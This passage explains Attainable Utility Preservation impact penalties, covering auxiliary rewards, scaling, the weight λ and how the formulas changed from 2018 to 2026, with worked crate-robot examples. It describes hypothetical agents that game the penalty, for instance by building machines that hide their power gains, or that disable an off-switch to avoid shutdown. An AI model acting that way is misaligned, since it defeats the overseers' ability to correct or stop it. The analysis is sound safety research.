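AUP-proj, which replaces the encoder with a random function of the screen, had mixed results in the main comparison. On append-still-easy, it earned less reward than AUP and had about as many side effects as DQN. On append-still, it was slightly worse than AUP on both reward and side effects. The paper gives conflicting accounts of append-spawn, though according to its discussion section AUP-proj worked well there. A random function of the screen is evidently not always enough, and the encoder seems to provide useful structure.

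Nobody has established what the encoder's number rewards in the game. The paper also suggests that the penalty may help the agent learn the task, since AUP sometimes learned faster than PPO. If so, some of AUP's good performance may not come from preserving abilities.

### Goals related to the task

Designers usually know something about what the agent could damage, and they can use that knowledge to choose the auxiliary set. Turner and colleagues suggest training a factory agent first to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets. The designers would keep the Q-functions it learns and use them as the auxiliary set when they give the agent a more ambitious job. The agent would then be penalised for breaking vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, without anyone having to list the ways these things can happen. For example, any damage that slows down widget-making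 changes the Q-values for that task, even if the designers never imagined that kind of damage.

The 2019 paper offers this as speculation and does not test it. Turner and colleagues give some theoretical support in the 2022 paper on delayed correction, where the agent has a probability distribution over what the correct reward might be. An auxiliary set can be read as a rough sample from that distribution. On this reading, designers should prefer goals they might turn out to want, and give more weight to the likelier ones. But Turner and colleagues also note that the distribution is hard to specify in practice, and they consider existing methods reasonably insensitive to it.

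Designers can also add a reward to protect one particular ability. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an AUP-style penalty whose auxiliary set can include a reward of 1 when the shutdown button works and 0 when it does not. Its proofs require only that the auxiliary utilities differ from the agent's other utilities. Overman and Bayati replace the Q-functions with arbitrary functions that score actions, such as a smaller language model's ratings.

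### The agent's own reward

Turner later proposed a variant in which the primary reward is the only auxiliary reward. He worried that a very capable agent could gain power without changing its auxiliary Q-values.

Suppose the only auxiliary reward function rewards the agent for staying switched on. The agent could build a machine that detects any attempt to pursue this reward and keeps the agent's chance of survival at its original level. Its auxiliary Q-value would then stay the same, however capable it became at its real task. Using the primary reward R as the auxiliary reward prevents this, because the agent cannot become better able to earn R without increasing its attainable utility for R.

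Before scaling, the variant's penalty is

max(E[V_R(s′) after a] − E[V_R(s′) after ∅], 0)

The penalty leaves out the immediate reward because the designers want the agent to earn it. It counts only increases in V_R, because completing a task that gives reward only once uses up that opportunity and so lowers V_R, and the agent shouldn't be penalized for this.

If the crate robot's primary reward is R₂, "right" raises its attainable utility from 9 to 10 and has a penalty of 1. "Down" lowers it to 0 and has no penalty, but the robot has no reason to do that. If the robot is instead heading for the loading bay, its reward ignores the crate, so jamming the crate in the corner does not lower the attainable utility that the penalty measures, and the penalty would not count a loss even if it did. The variant defends against agents that accumulate power, but it gives up the protection against ordinary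 side effects that AUP was designed to provide.

Even as a limit on power, the penalty still has loopholes. The agent could build a second machine that pursues R and also restrains the agent, so that the agent's own attainable utility is the same whether it acts or does nothing. The penalty would then be zero and would not limit what the second machine does.

### From auxiliary goals to the correct one

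Apart from the own-reward variant, all these choices rely on protecting some goals in order to protect another. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A bad side effect lowers the attainable utility of the correct reward.
2. Attainable utilities tend to move together across rewards.
3. Therefore, an agent that preserves its attainable utility for the auxiliary rewards will tend to preserve it for the correct one.

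The 2022 paper's claim about bad side effects is true by definition, but the definition refers to what the agent can attain. People can lose an ability that the robot keeps, like the worker who cannot pull the crate back. The penalty may also miss brief harms. If the robot knocks somebody over and they recover within a few steps, the future is much as it was. Those few steps may score very badly under the correct reward, but under a random auxiliary reward they count for about as much as a short detour.

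The claim that attainable utilities move together began as an intuition. Turner and colleagues observe that going hiking means you can't reach the airport as quickly, though the two goals are unrelated. Turner said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that dying keeps you from achieving either of two goals and that moving faster probably helps with both. Turner also acknowledged having no formal explanation when writing the 2019 paper.

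When the crate goes into the corner, 65% of uniformly random rewards lose attainable utility and 35% gain, which is only a modest tendency to move in the same direction. The sizes of the changes differ far more. At γ = 0.9, a loss can reach 10, while a gain can never exceed 1. Goals that needed the lost options can be set back a long way, while goals that did not need them gain at most a small head start. The penalty relies more on this asymmetry than on any general correlation.

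Turner and colleagues argue that attainable utilities are related because they needed so few random rewards. If they were unrelated, designers would have to generate an enormous number before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects", yet five were enough. The argument works for the gridworlds, but those levels have only dozens of states, so one bad push can remove a large share of what the agent could do and change attainable utility for most random goals. SafeLife is better evidence because it is much larger. Turner and colleagues hypothesize that destroying a pattern there lowers attainable utility for a wide range of rewards, which would explain why a single one works, but they did not measure the correlation.

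Even when both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the auxiliary set covers whatever the correct reward depends on. The full set of indicators does so under the conditions given above. A smaller set may not, and it is more likely to miss effects far from the agent. Turner gives the example of a free-ranging robot whose large effect on something a mile away may not change any of its auxiliary value estimates.

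Turner and colleagues tested the conclusion directly in 2022. In the crate level and the level with the pacing human, they compared an ordinary agent with an AUP agent that had 20 random auxiliary rewards. Each agent acted for ten steps before being told the true reward, then pursued it as well as possible. Its score was the discounted true reward from both phases. They repeated the scoring for 1,000 random true rewards that neither agent had seen.

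| True reward | AUP's advantage, crate level | AUP's advantage, human level |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random rewards: share on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| 1,000 random rewards: mean advantage | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random rewards: median advantage | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| goal reached, side effect penalised | 472 | 495 |
| the same reward with its sign reversed | −2 | −20 |

At the paper's discount factor, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 250, so the mean advantage on the crate level is about 6% of the maximum. On the human level, AUP did no better than the ordinary agent for a typical random reward, and the paper doesn't explain why. The test also favoured AUP, because the auxiliary rewards and the random true rewards came from the same distribution, which won't be the case for real designers' goals.

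The large advantages in the fourth row are less informative, since AUP was built to pass these cases. The last row is more interesting because it rewards the agent for *causing* the side effect, yet AUP loses very little. An agent that has left the crate alone for ten steps can still jam it in the corner afterwards, but it can't undo the jam. Preserving options therefore protected both a goal and its opposite, which is what designers need if they don't know which way their reward is wrong.

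### The bucket of water

This leaves open which changes an agent should avoid. Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues in *Reversible changes* that no impact measure can settle the question without some knowledge of human values.

In Armstrong's example, a robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands in front of it. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The fastest route kicks the bucket into the pool. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If an industrial process needs that exact balance of salts, restoring it takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath of somebody's late husband, nothing can restore it.

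The robot cannot rely on always walking round the bucket to be safe. Armstrong says that almost every action is irreversible for some conceivable goal, so an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing. The robot has to kick the bucket in some cases and walk round it in others, and only human preferences distinguish these cases.

Suppose three auxiliary rewards each give 1 per step, one for the right amount of water, one for the right salts and one for the original molecules. Suppose also that refilling the bucket takes one step and rebalancing the salts takes ten. At γ = 0.9, kicking the bucket adds 0.9, 5.9 and 9 to the penalty, for a total of 15.8. The total is the same for all three buckets, although it should be small for the first one.

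Turner replied in the comments that this was the wrong framing. In his view, AUP doesn't try to work out what people would mind, and there is no real risk in leaving the bucket alone. The point is to keep the agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get it to do what they want. Krakovna thought this missed the core of the objection, which was that a measure that uses no information about human values may give the same penalty for kicking a precious bucket as a worthless one.

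Krakovna's own answer was to use weights. The weight λ can express how much the task matters compared with the bucket. If the robot is crossing the pool to put out a fire, the designers can set λ low enough for it to kick the bucket. Weights on the individual auxiliary rewards can express what matters about the water:

| What people care about | Weights on amount, salts, molecules | Penalty for kicking |
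|---|---|---|
| a bucketful of water | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9 |
| the salt balance too | 1, 1, 0 | 6.8 |
| this very water | 1, 1, 1 | 15.8 |

Krakovna added that designers might infer such weights from the state of the world when the agent starts. She also said that a penalty may use human preferences as long as it needs less information about them than fully learning people's values would. Armstrong agreed, since people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact.

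Michael Cohen partly defended unweighted AUP in the same discussion. He argued that most goals don't depend on particular molecules, and that losing the salt mixture sets back the goals that need it by roughly what it takes to make more. Even without information about human preferences, AUP would therefore give a larger penalty for losing a useful mixture that is hard to replace than for losing one that is easy to replace. This could work for the industrial bucket, though Cohen was unsure that AUP behaves so neatly. The argument fails for the bath water because the water is useless for nearly every goal except the one that matters to its owner.

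Choosing weights requires some of the work that AUP was supposed to save. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the total mass of waste. The AI may choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen, and changing λ only makes the plant run more or less. AUP's auxiliary rewards could distinguish the two kinds of waste, but only if the designers choose rewards that reflect the difference. Lindner and colleagues point out that designers can misspecify these rewards too, and regard the choice as an open problem.

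## The weight λ and the scale it depends on

The weights on the individual auxiliary rewards determine which abilities matter most. Together, λ, which multiplies the penalty, and SCALE, which divides it, determine how much all these abilities matter compared with the task.

λ works as an exchange rate, since each unit of scaled penalty (PENALTY divided by SCALE) costs the agent λ units of primary reward. At λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner. If λ is large enough, the no-op beats every action that has a penalty, because its own penalty is always zero.

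### The crate's two thresholds

In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues offer two ways to choose SCALE. One is the penalty of some mild action. The other, which they used in their experiments, is the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary rewards after a no-op:

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s,∅), summing over i = 1, …, N

When the crate is on its mark, the no-op's Q-values are 10, 8.1 and 8.1, so SCALE is 26.2. The scaled penalties are 2.61/26.2 = 0.100 for "right" and 18/26.2 = 0.687 for "down".

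Suppose the robot makes a single choice and nothing afterwards counts. Jamming the crate in the corner earns a primary reward of 1, pushing it onto open floor earns 0.8, and doing nothing earns 0. The AUP rewards are

- down: 1 − 0.687λ
- right: 0.8 − 0.100λ
- no-op: 0

"Down" beats "right" as long as 0.587λ is less than 0.2, so λ must be below about 0.34. "Right" beats the no-op until 0.100λ reaches 0.8, at a λ of about 8.0. The robot therefore jams the crate if λ is below 0.34, makes the recoverable push if λ is between 0.34 and 8.0, and does nothing if λ is above 8.0.

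The top of the acceptable range for λ is more than twenty times the bottom here, and a higher discount factor widens the range further. At γ = 0.996, the scaled penalties are 0.004 and 0.668, and the thresholds are 0.30 and 200. Delays add little to the penalty at this discount factor, so λ has to be very large before it discourages a recoverable push.

None of these values means anything without SCALE. The next table keeps γ at 0.9 and divides the same raw penalties by different numbers:

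| Divide PENALTY by | Robot jams the crate below | Robot does nothing above | Choice at λ = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the no-op's Q-values, 26.2 | 0.34 | 8.0 | down |
| the number of auxiliary rewards, 3 | 0.039 | 0.92 | right |
| the penalty of "right", 2.61 | 0.034 | 0.80 | right |
| nothing | 0.013 | 0.31 | no-op |

With λ at 0.32 throughout, the robot can do any of the three things, depending on the divisor.

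### Changing the units

The size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary. A designer can give 10 per step instead of 1, or add a constant to every step's reward, and still describe the same goal. Turner and colleagues prove two results about such changes.

The first concerns the auxiliary rewards. Replace every R_i with c·R_i + b, where c is positive. If the process never ends, the extra b arrives at every step whatever the agent does, and adds b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ) to every Q-value. The best behaviour for R_i stays the same, so

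new Q_i(s,a) = c · Q_i(s,a) + b/(1 − γ)

The penalty subtracts one Q-value from another, so b/(1 − γ) cancels and PENALTY is multiplied by c. If SCALE is the penalty of a mild action, it is also multiplied by c, and the ratio PENALTY/SCALE does not change.

The second result concerns the primary reward. Replace R with c·R + b and λ with c·λ. The new AUP reward is

c·R + b − c·λ · PENALTY/SCALE = c · R_AUP + b

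which has the same optimal policy as R_AUP. In the crate example, rewards of 100 and 80 in place of 1 and 0.8 would move the thresholds to 34 and 803. A designer who changes the units of the task reward and forgets to change λ has changed how cautious the agent is.

The first result does not fully cover the SCALE that the experiments used. That SCALE is a sum of Q-values, so it grows by a factor of c, as it should, but it also gains b/(1 − γ) from every auxiliary reward. Adding 1 to each of the three crate rewards leaves PENALTY at 2.61 and 18 but raises SCALE by 3 × 10 to 56.2, which moves the thresholds to 0.73 and 17. At λ = 0.67, the robot now jams the crate instead of making the recoverable push, though no goal has changed. Subtracting 0.9 from each reward is worse, because SCALE falls to −0.8 and the agent would earn a bonus for its impact. This is why Turner and colleagues allow the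 sum only for positive auxiliary rewards.

Scaling by the penalty of a mild action avoids the problem with constants and makes λ easy to interpret, as the primary reward needed to justify one mild action. But someone has to decide what counts as mild, and the action needs a positive penalty in every state. "Right" would not work in the crate example, because once the crate is in the corner, none of the robot's actions has a penalty, so SCALE would be zero and the formula would divide by it.

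A third possibility is to scale each term separately. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) does this for a state-change penalty, dividing the weight on each variable by the largest distance between any two of its values, so that each variable contributes between 0 and λ. Applied to attainable utilities, this scaling would be unaffected by added constants, but it would magnify rewards whose attainable utility hardly varies. In the crate world, V₁ and V₂ each range over 10 and V₃ only over 1.9, because the robot can always get the crate into the corner. Dividing each term by its range gives a penalty of 0.61 for "right" and 2.18 for "down", so "down" is penalized 3.6 times as much as "right", instead of 6.9 times.

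Both invariance results also require that the process never ends. If reaching a goal square ends the episode, a constant bonus at each step rewards the agent for staying away from it. For example, if a 20-step level gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 is added to the reward for every step, waiting until time runs out earns nearly 2, while walking to the goal in five steps earns about 1.5.

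### Why reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ

Most of the 2019 gridworlds had a goal of this kind, worth 1, and this gives λ a natural upper limit. After the episode ends, the agent can collect no more auxiliary reward, so Turner and colleagues set every Q_i for the final action to zero. The penalty for that action is

PENALTY = Σ |0 − Q_i(s,∅)| = Σ Q_i(s,∅) = SCALE

The scaled penalty is therefore 1, and the AUP reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative, and the agent does better by never finishing. The limit on λ was 1 in every level, even though the levels differed and the auxiliary rewards were random, because PENALTY and SCALE cancel.

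The zero is a slight simplification if an auxiliary reward function gives reward for the state in which the last step begins. In the crate model, a final action taken from M would still receive a reward of 1 under R₁, so its penalty would be 25.2 and its scaled penalty 0.96. When γ is 0.996, the difference is negligible.

The same reasoning limits how much the penalty can deter. When auxiliary rewards are never negative, an action can lower a Q-value by at most Q_i(s,∅), so an action that causes only losses has a scaled penalty of at most 1. This subtracts at most λ from the agent's reward, however far ahead the agent looks. If λ also has to stay below 1 for the agent to finish its task, then the penalty for wrecking everything in one step is smaller than the reward for completing one task. That was enough for the crate level, where the safe route takes only a couple of extra steps. It might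 not be enough where the safe route gives up much more reward.

Gains have no such limit. In the earlier example of a robot about to be switched off, disabling the switch had a PENALTY of 9. SCALE is only 1, so the scaled penalty is also 9, and at γ = 0.996 it is 249. Dividing by the no-op's Q-values therefore penalizes escaping an imminent shutdown especially severely.

### How λ behaved in the experiments

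The default in the 2019 gridworlds was λ = 0.67, which leaves 0.33 of the reward for reaching the goal. When Turner and colleagues varied λ in the crate level, the agent caused the side effect again at small values because the scaled penalty was too weak to justify the detour. The agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1, as the derivation predicts.

In the off-switch level, the model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. This was probably because the goal was no longer worth reaching at that weight, so the agent had no reason to stay on. The penalty had probably not become better at detecting the effect of disabling the switch early, since the agent's one-step comparison misses most of that effect.

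In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by the number of auxiliary rewards (one by default) and left out SCALE. They raised λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 while the agent trained on the AUP reward. The gradual increase lets the agent learn the task first, since an agent that faces the full penalty from the start may settle on doing nothing before it learns how to earn reward.

They also tried final λ values of 0.5, 1 and 5 on append-still-easy. The agent became more conservative at 0.5 and stopped moving at 1 and 5. The crate robot also stops moving when λ is above 8.0. They tested nothing below 0.1, so the results don't show how far λ could fall before the side effects returned.

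A λ of 0.1 in SafeLife can't be compared directly with 0.67 in the gridworlds because, without SCALE, the penalty's strength depends on the units of the encoder's output. The same problem affects comparisons between AUP and AUP-proj, which replaced the encoder with a random function of the screen. The published λ for AUP-proj is 0.001, a hundredth of AUP's final value, but its auxiliary reward may have taken larger values. λ alone therefore can't show which agent faced the stronger penalty, and AUP-proj's mixed results may be due in part to a difference in penalty strength as well as the missing encoder.

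Other penalties can also make an agent freeze. *RLVP* (2026), which trains agents with penalties that a program can check, calls this the inaction trap. In every run that used the penalty without a reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero.

### What the number might stand for

A designer can choose λ more easily if it represents something they have an opinion about. Turner and colleagues suggest that, "loosely speaking", λ represents how far the designers think the primary reward may be misspecified. Lindner and colleagues add two interpretations. In the one from statistics, the penalty encodes a prior belief about how the agent should behave, and λ controls how far the primary reward can move the agent away from it. In the one from optimisation, λ stands in for a limit on the penalty. For example, the crate robot pushes right when told to earn as much as it can with a scaled penalty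 of at most 0.5, and it does the same with any λ between 0.34 and 8.0.

The 2022 paper on delayed correction comes closest to deriving a value. Turner and colleagues suppose that at each step there is a probability p that the human reveals the true reward. The agent's best behaviour before then maximises

(1 − p) · (expected reward now) + p · (average attainable utility over the candidate rewards)

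Dividing by 1 − p turns the weight on attainable utility into p/(1 − p). If the human takes 10 steps on average, p is 0.1 and the weight is 1/9. If the human takes 100 steps, the weight is 1/99. An agent should therefore care more about keeping its options open when its designers will correct it soon, because it will need those options sooner.

This formula is a sensible guide to what λ should depend on, but designers cannot use its value directly in AUP. The derived objective has no SCALE and rewards gains in attainable utility, whereas AUP penalises them. The paper's experiments didn't use the formula. They set λ to 0.01, although the agent learned the true reward after ten steps.

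### Lowering λ without overshooting

In practice designers tune λ by trial. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* recommends lowering it until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't conservative enough. In 2017 Armstrong and Levinstein considered the same procedure for their own penalty and thought it unsafe. The designers might lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next reduction might skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein also feared there might be no useful range, because the mere fact that a powerful AI had done something could be reported and discussed, and could affect economic policy or later AI research, so any action would have a large impact.

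Lindner and colleagues raise the first objection about reductions of a fixed size, and the crate example illustrates it. If λ starts at 100 and falls by 10 each time, the robot does nothing at every value down to 10, then jams the crate when λ reaches 0.

In 2020 Turner worked out when this kind of tuning is safe. Let each plan have a utility u, the total discounted primary reward it earns, and an impact I, its total discounted penalty before multiplying by λ. The agent picks the plan with the largest u − λI. If plan B has more utility and more impact than plan A, then B overtakes A once

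λ < (u_B − u_A) / (I_B − I_A)

For the two pushes this is 0.2/0.587, the 0.34 found above.

As λ falls, the agent moves to plans with more utility and more impact, and each move adds more penalty per unit of utility than the last. The crate robot's first 0.8 of reward adds 0.100 of scaled penalty, and the remaining 0.2 adds 0.587. A plan that gains too little utility for its penalty is not chosen at any λ. Suppose the recoverable push earned only 0.1. As λ fell, "down" would overtake the no-op at 1.46, before the push did at 1.0, so no value of λ would make the robot push right. The same is true if the push earns any reward below 0.145. Armstrong and Levinstein's missing range can therefore occur even when a safe and useful action exists. An agent with a hard limit on the penalty would still find that action. Turner nevertheless concentrates on the weighted version, because it tends to make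 catastrophic plans appear later as the designers loosen the penalty.

Designers need a gap between the λ at which the agent becomes useful and the λ at which it becomes dangerous. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, some plan, such as doing nothing, has no impact, and every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least I_cat. A catastrophic plan then scores at most 1 − λ·I_cat, so it cannot beat the no-impact plan while λ is above 1/I_cat.

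Now suppose the reasonable plans have utilities from u_low to u_high and impacts of at most I_ok. The best of them scores at least u_high − λ·I_ok. Once λ is below (u_high − u_low)/I_ok, this is more than u_low, so it beats every plan too poor to count as reasonable. Between the two values of λ, the agent must choose something that is both good enough and not catastrophic. Turner says there is a buffer of α if the upper value is at least 1 + α times the lower one, which holds when

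I_cat / I_ok ≥ (1 + α) / (u_high − u_low)

In Turner's example, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ in utility by 0.3. λ can therefore fall by a factor of 10 × 0.3 = 3 between the point where the agent is sure to be useful and the point where it might be dangerous, so α is 2. A sharper version requires a catastrophe to score higher than a reasonable plan instead of higher than inaction. If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, the factor rises to 4.5. Turner calls this a buffer of 4.5, but by the definition the buffer is 3.5.

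The criterion is cautious. If anything in the crate example with a reward of at least 0.5 counts as good enough, except jamming the crate, then the impact ratio is 6.9 and the utility gap is 0.3. These values guarantee only a range from about 3.0 down to 1.46, a factor of 2.1. The real range runs from 8.0 to 0.34, a factor more than ten times as large. But the designers can get the guarantee from a few rough estimates, without listing every plan the agent might consider.

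To loosen the penalty, designers should divide λ by a constant smaller than 1 + α, where α is the buffer, instead of subtracting a constant from it. With a buffer of 2, halving λ cannot skip the safe range. If λ starts at 100, the crate robot does nothing at 50, 25 and 12.5, and makes the recoverable push at 6.25.

A buffer is only a ratio, so designers can't use it to choose a starting value for λ. They can't tell from it whether λ = 1 is above the safe range or far below it, and if they start too low, the first trial may be catastrophic. Turner suggests starting with an allowance no larger than the impact of a trivial action, such as making one paperclip, and increasing it from there. The 2018 version of AUP measured its penalty against a reference action of this kind, called the impact unit.

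All of this assumes an impact measure that scores catastrophes high and reasonable plans low. Turner's theorem takes the ratio I_cat/I_ok as given, and any estimate of it will be informal. AUP doesn't always make this ratio large. On the slope, pushing the crate into the corner has a penalty of zero, so the ratio is zero and no λ prevents the loss. The ratio can also collapse because ordinary actions score too high. Lindner and colleagues describe chaotic environments in which any movement changes the future a great deal, for example by altering the weather. If the measure scores a change in one afternoon's rain about as high as a hurricane, the agent does nothing until λ is very small, and then the penalty no longer restrains it. Bounded utility also matters, because a catastrophe with unlimited reward could outweigh any penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore ask for a bounded task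 reward, with a maximum that the AI can easily get close to.

Overman and Bayati propose adjusting λ while the agent is in use, raising it after an observed loss and lowering it slightly after each harmless step, so that the long-run rate of losses stays within a target the designers choose. Because λ rises only after a loss, the method suits occasional, tolerable mistakes better than irreversible ones, such as pushing a crate into a corner.

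## How the formula changed from 2018 to 2026

Papers on AUP give different formulas under the same name. In 2020, Turner and colleagues cited their 2019 paper for the definition of the AUP reward, but used a mean where the 2019 paper has a sum divided by SCALE. Every version compares what the agent could achieve after acting with what it could achieve after doing nothing. The versions vary in how they combine these differences, what they divide by and whether they include past penalties, and the oldest is the most elaborate.

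### The 2018 version

Turner introduced AUP in 2018 in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout. The post was about very capable future agents, so its definition assumes unlimited computing power. Turner took the planning formula from AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, and noticed only several months later that it resembled Q-values.

This agent has a history of its actions and observations instead of states, and a model that gives the probability of each next observation. A utility function u assigns a number from 0 to 1 to a stretch of history. If somebody switches the agent off, it observes nothing more, and every utility function assigns 0 to an empty stretch.

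The attainable utility of u, after history h and action a, is the result of planning as well as possible for u over the next m steps:

Q_u(h,a) = E max E max … E [u(the stretch from a to m steps later)]

Each E averages over the next observation, and each max selects the best next action for u. The function u assigns one value to the whole sequence of actions and observations, rather than adding up discounted rewards step by step, so it can express a goal such as doing something exactly once.

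The auxiliary set contains every computable utility function. The penalty for the action a_k in a plan is

Penalty(a_k) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) · |E[Q_u without a_k] − E[Q_u with a_k]|, summing over all u

where ℓ(u) is the length of u's description in bits. A function that takes ten more bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight. The weights add up to at most 1, so the penalty lies between 0 and 1.

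Before comparing the two attainable utilities, the agent simulates waiting for the remaining steps of its plan. Suppose it plans to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. To calculate the penalty for walking, it compares opening the door, walking and waiting one step with opening the door and waiting two steps. Turner also suggested calculating the penalty immediately after the action and using the larger of the two values, to catch effects that fade during the wait.

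A formula that assumes the agent waits after acting penalises actions that are safe only if the agent follows them up. In one of Turner's grid worlds, the agent had to reach its goal without running over a dog. Stopping in the dog's path would have been harmful, so the agent put off entering the path until near the end of its plan, when the formula assumed little further waiting.

### Impact units and a budget

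To give the penalty a scale, Turner imagined a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The penalty for triggering it is the *impact unit*. The agent recalculates this at every step and keeps the smallest non-zero value so far. The designers choose a budget of N impact units (N here is the size of the budget, not the number of auxiliary rewards), and the agent scores each plan by

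u′ = u_A − Σ Penalty(a_k) / (N · ImpactUnit), summing over the actions in the plan

where u_A is the utility function for its task. In the later notation, 1/N is λ and the impact unit is SCALE.

In one of Turner's examples, the agent can knock over a bucket, which paints a square, or enter a closet through a one-way door. Four equally weighted utilities reward a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it. Painting rules out only the unpainted square, so its penalty is 1/4. Entering the closet rules out painting and being outside, so its penalty is 1/2. With N = 1 and an impact unit of 0.5, the scaled penalties are 0.5 and 1. If the task is to paint the square, painting scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, doing nothing scores 0 and entering the closet scores −1, so the agent paints.

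The budget stops the agent from taking any action whose penalty exceeds N impact units, whatever the action would achieve, since u_A is at most 1 and doing nothing scores at least 0. The later AUP reward has no such limit, because a large enough primary reward can outweigh any penalty.

The crate example illustrates the budget, with the recoverable push and its penalty of 2.61 as the reference action. As before, the recoverable push earns 0.8 and the push into the corner earns 1. With N = 1 the robot does nothing. From N = 2 to N = 29 it makes the recoverable push, and at N = 30 it jams the crate in the corner.

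The agent also carries past penalties forward. Suppose pressing a button has a scaled penalty of 0.1 and a good chance of succeeding. An agent that only looks ahead could press it, fail, find the next press just as attractive and keep pressing indefinitely. Turner therefore subtracts all past penalties from the score of every plan except doing nothing from now on. Once their total exceeds 1, no active plan can outscore doing nothing, and the agent stays idle until the total resets at the end of a long period, such as a hundred years.

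Turner rules out some actions by giving them a penalty of 1.01, just above the highest possible utility. These include any action that the agent expects to raise the impact unit, since a larger unit would loosen its budget. If the impact unit is zero, every action except the no-op gets this penalty. Turner also considered ruling out actions that make the agent's own goal no more attainable than doing nothing would. An agent might take such actions to game the penalty, for example by delaying an impact until after the period ends.

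### The "no free attainable utility" theorem

Turner proved that an agent can't change its prospects for its own goal without changing them for some other goal. In symbols, if

Q_{u_A}(h,a) ≠ Q_{u_A}(h,∅)

then some other computable utility function u also has Q_u(h,a) ≠ Q_u(h,∅).

Turner's proof runs as follows. If a helps with u_A, it must make some observation that u_A scores highly more likely, and any other function that scores this observation highly must gain too. A commenter objected that a may also make bad observations more likely, so the other function need not gain overall. The commenter's repair was to build u by hand. Let u be 1 for any stretch that begins with a and 0 for any other. Then Q_u(h,a) is 1 and Q_u(h,∅) is 0. (If u_A happens to be this very function, half of it will do.)

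The repaired proof never uses the assumption that action a affects the agent's goal, so it works for any action other than the no-op, including one that achieves nothing. The theorem therefore can't show that the penalty grows with the size of an effect, only that there is a difference for at least one function. Turner acknowledged that it isn't enough to show that the measure penalises every impactful action.

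The proof also leaves a gap between the theorem and the penalty. It constructs a utility function u that scores a period including the action a, but the penalty scores only what happens after the agent has waited until the end of its plan. A function that only checks which action the agent took earlier therefore adds nothing to the penalty.

The theorem also requires the full set of computable functions and can fail with a finite set. For example, if the robot's task is to make the warehouse floor pink, pressing the button that turns it pink advances the robot's goal, but the penalty under the three crate rewards is zero.

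### From histories to Markov decision processes

Nobody can calculate a sum over all computable utility functions. Turner's own 2018 experiments used a finite set instead, with one indicator for each arrangement of the board. In 2019, Turner and colleagues rebuilt the definition on a Markov decision process, so that an agent could learn the penalty by Q-learning:

| 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|
| histories of actions and observations | states |
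| the best plan for u over m steps | Q-values with discount factor γ |
| all computable utilities, weighted by 2^(−ℓ(u)) | a finite auxiliary set, equally weighted |
| waiting out the plan | one no-op, or a rollout |
| impact unit | SCALE |
| budget of N impact units | weight λ |
| past penalties carried forward | no equivalent |

The 2020 paper drops SCALE, replaces the sum with a mean and restricts the auxiliary rewards to functions of the state:

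R(s,a) − λ · (mean over i of |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|)

Krakovna and colleagues, in a revision of their 2018 paper, also take a mean, but compare the values of two states:

R(s,a) − β · (mean over i of |V_i(b) − V_i(s′)|)

Here s′ is the state the agent has reached and b is the baseline state. They treat this as one member of a family in which designers can choose what has value, how to weight it and whether gains count. Relative reachability belongs to the same family.

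In 2026, Overman and Bayati replaced the Q-values with arbitrary numerical scores and left out SCALE, because their method adjusts λ during use.

With the crate on its mark, the MDP versions give these penalties before multiplying by λ or β:

| Version | down | right | down ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, sum before scaling | 18 | 2.61 | 6.9 |
| 2019, sum divided by SCALE | 0.687 | 0.100 | 6.9 |
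| 2020, mean of Q-value differences | 6 | 0.87 | 6.9 |
| Krakovna and colleagues, mean of state-value differences | 6.67 | 0.97 | 6.9 |

### What λ can and cannot absorb

The ratio is the same in every row, so at this state the versions differ only by a constant factor, which adjusting λ can offset. A weight of 1 on the unscaled sum has the same effect as a weight of 26.2 on the scaled sum, 3 on the mean of Q-value differences or 2.7 on the mean of state-value differences.

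λ can also make up for a change in the size of the auxiliary set, provided the designers remember to adjust it. Suppose they add 97 constant rewards of 1 per step to the three crate rewards. These detect nothing, so the sum for "down" remains 18. But the mean falls from 6 to 0.18, and the scaled penalty falls from 0.687 to 0.018.

No single λ can reproduce the effect of SCALE across different states. If an action lowers one auxiliary Q-value by 0.9 wherever the robot takes it, the scaled penalty is 0.034 with the crate on its mark, where SCALE is 26.2, and 0.09 with the crate in the corner, where SCALE is 10. The 2019 formula therefore makes the robot more careful with its remaining options after it has lost others, while the 2020 formula penalizes the same loss equally in every state.

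The versions also differ in how they handle randomness. Formulas based on Q-values give the hard yank and the careful pull the same penalty, whatever the weight, even though the yank has a one-in-ten chance of losing the crate. Krakovna and colleagues compare the state that actually results, so their formula gives an average penalty of 1.54 for the yank and 0.94 for the careful pull.

λ can't replace the 2018 budget either. Suppose each of a long series of actions earns 0.8 and has a scaled penalty of 0.1. At λ = 1, an agent trained on the AUP reward gains 0.7 each time and has no reason to stop. With the same scaled penalties, the 2018 agent stops after ten actions at most, because it counts what it has already used. The later versions treat past penalties as sunk costs, so they limit the rate of impact relative to reward, not the total.

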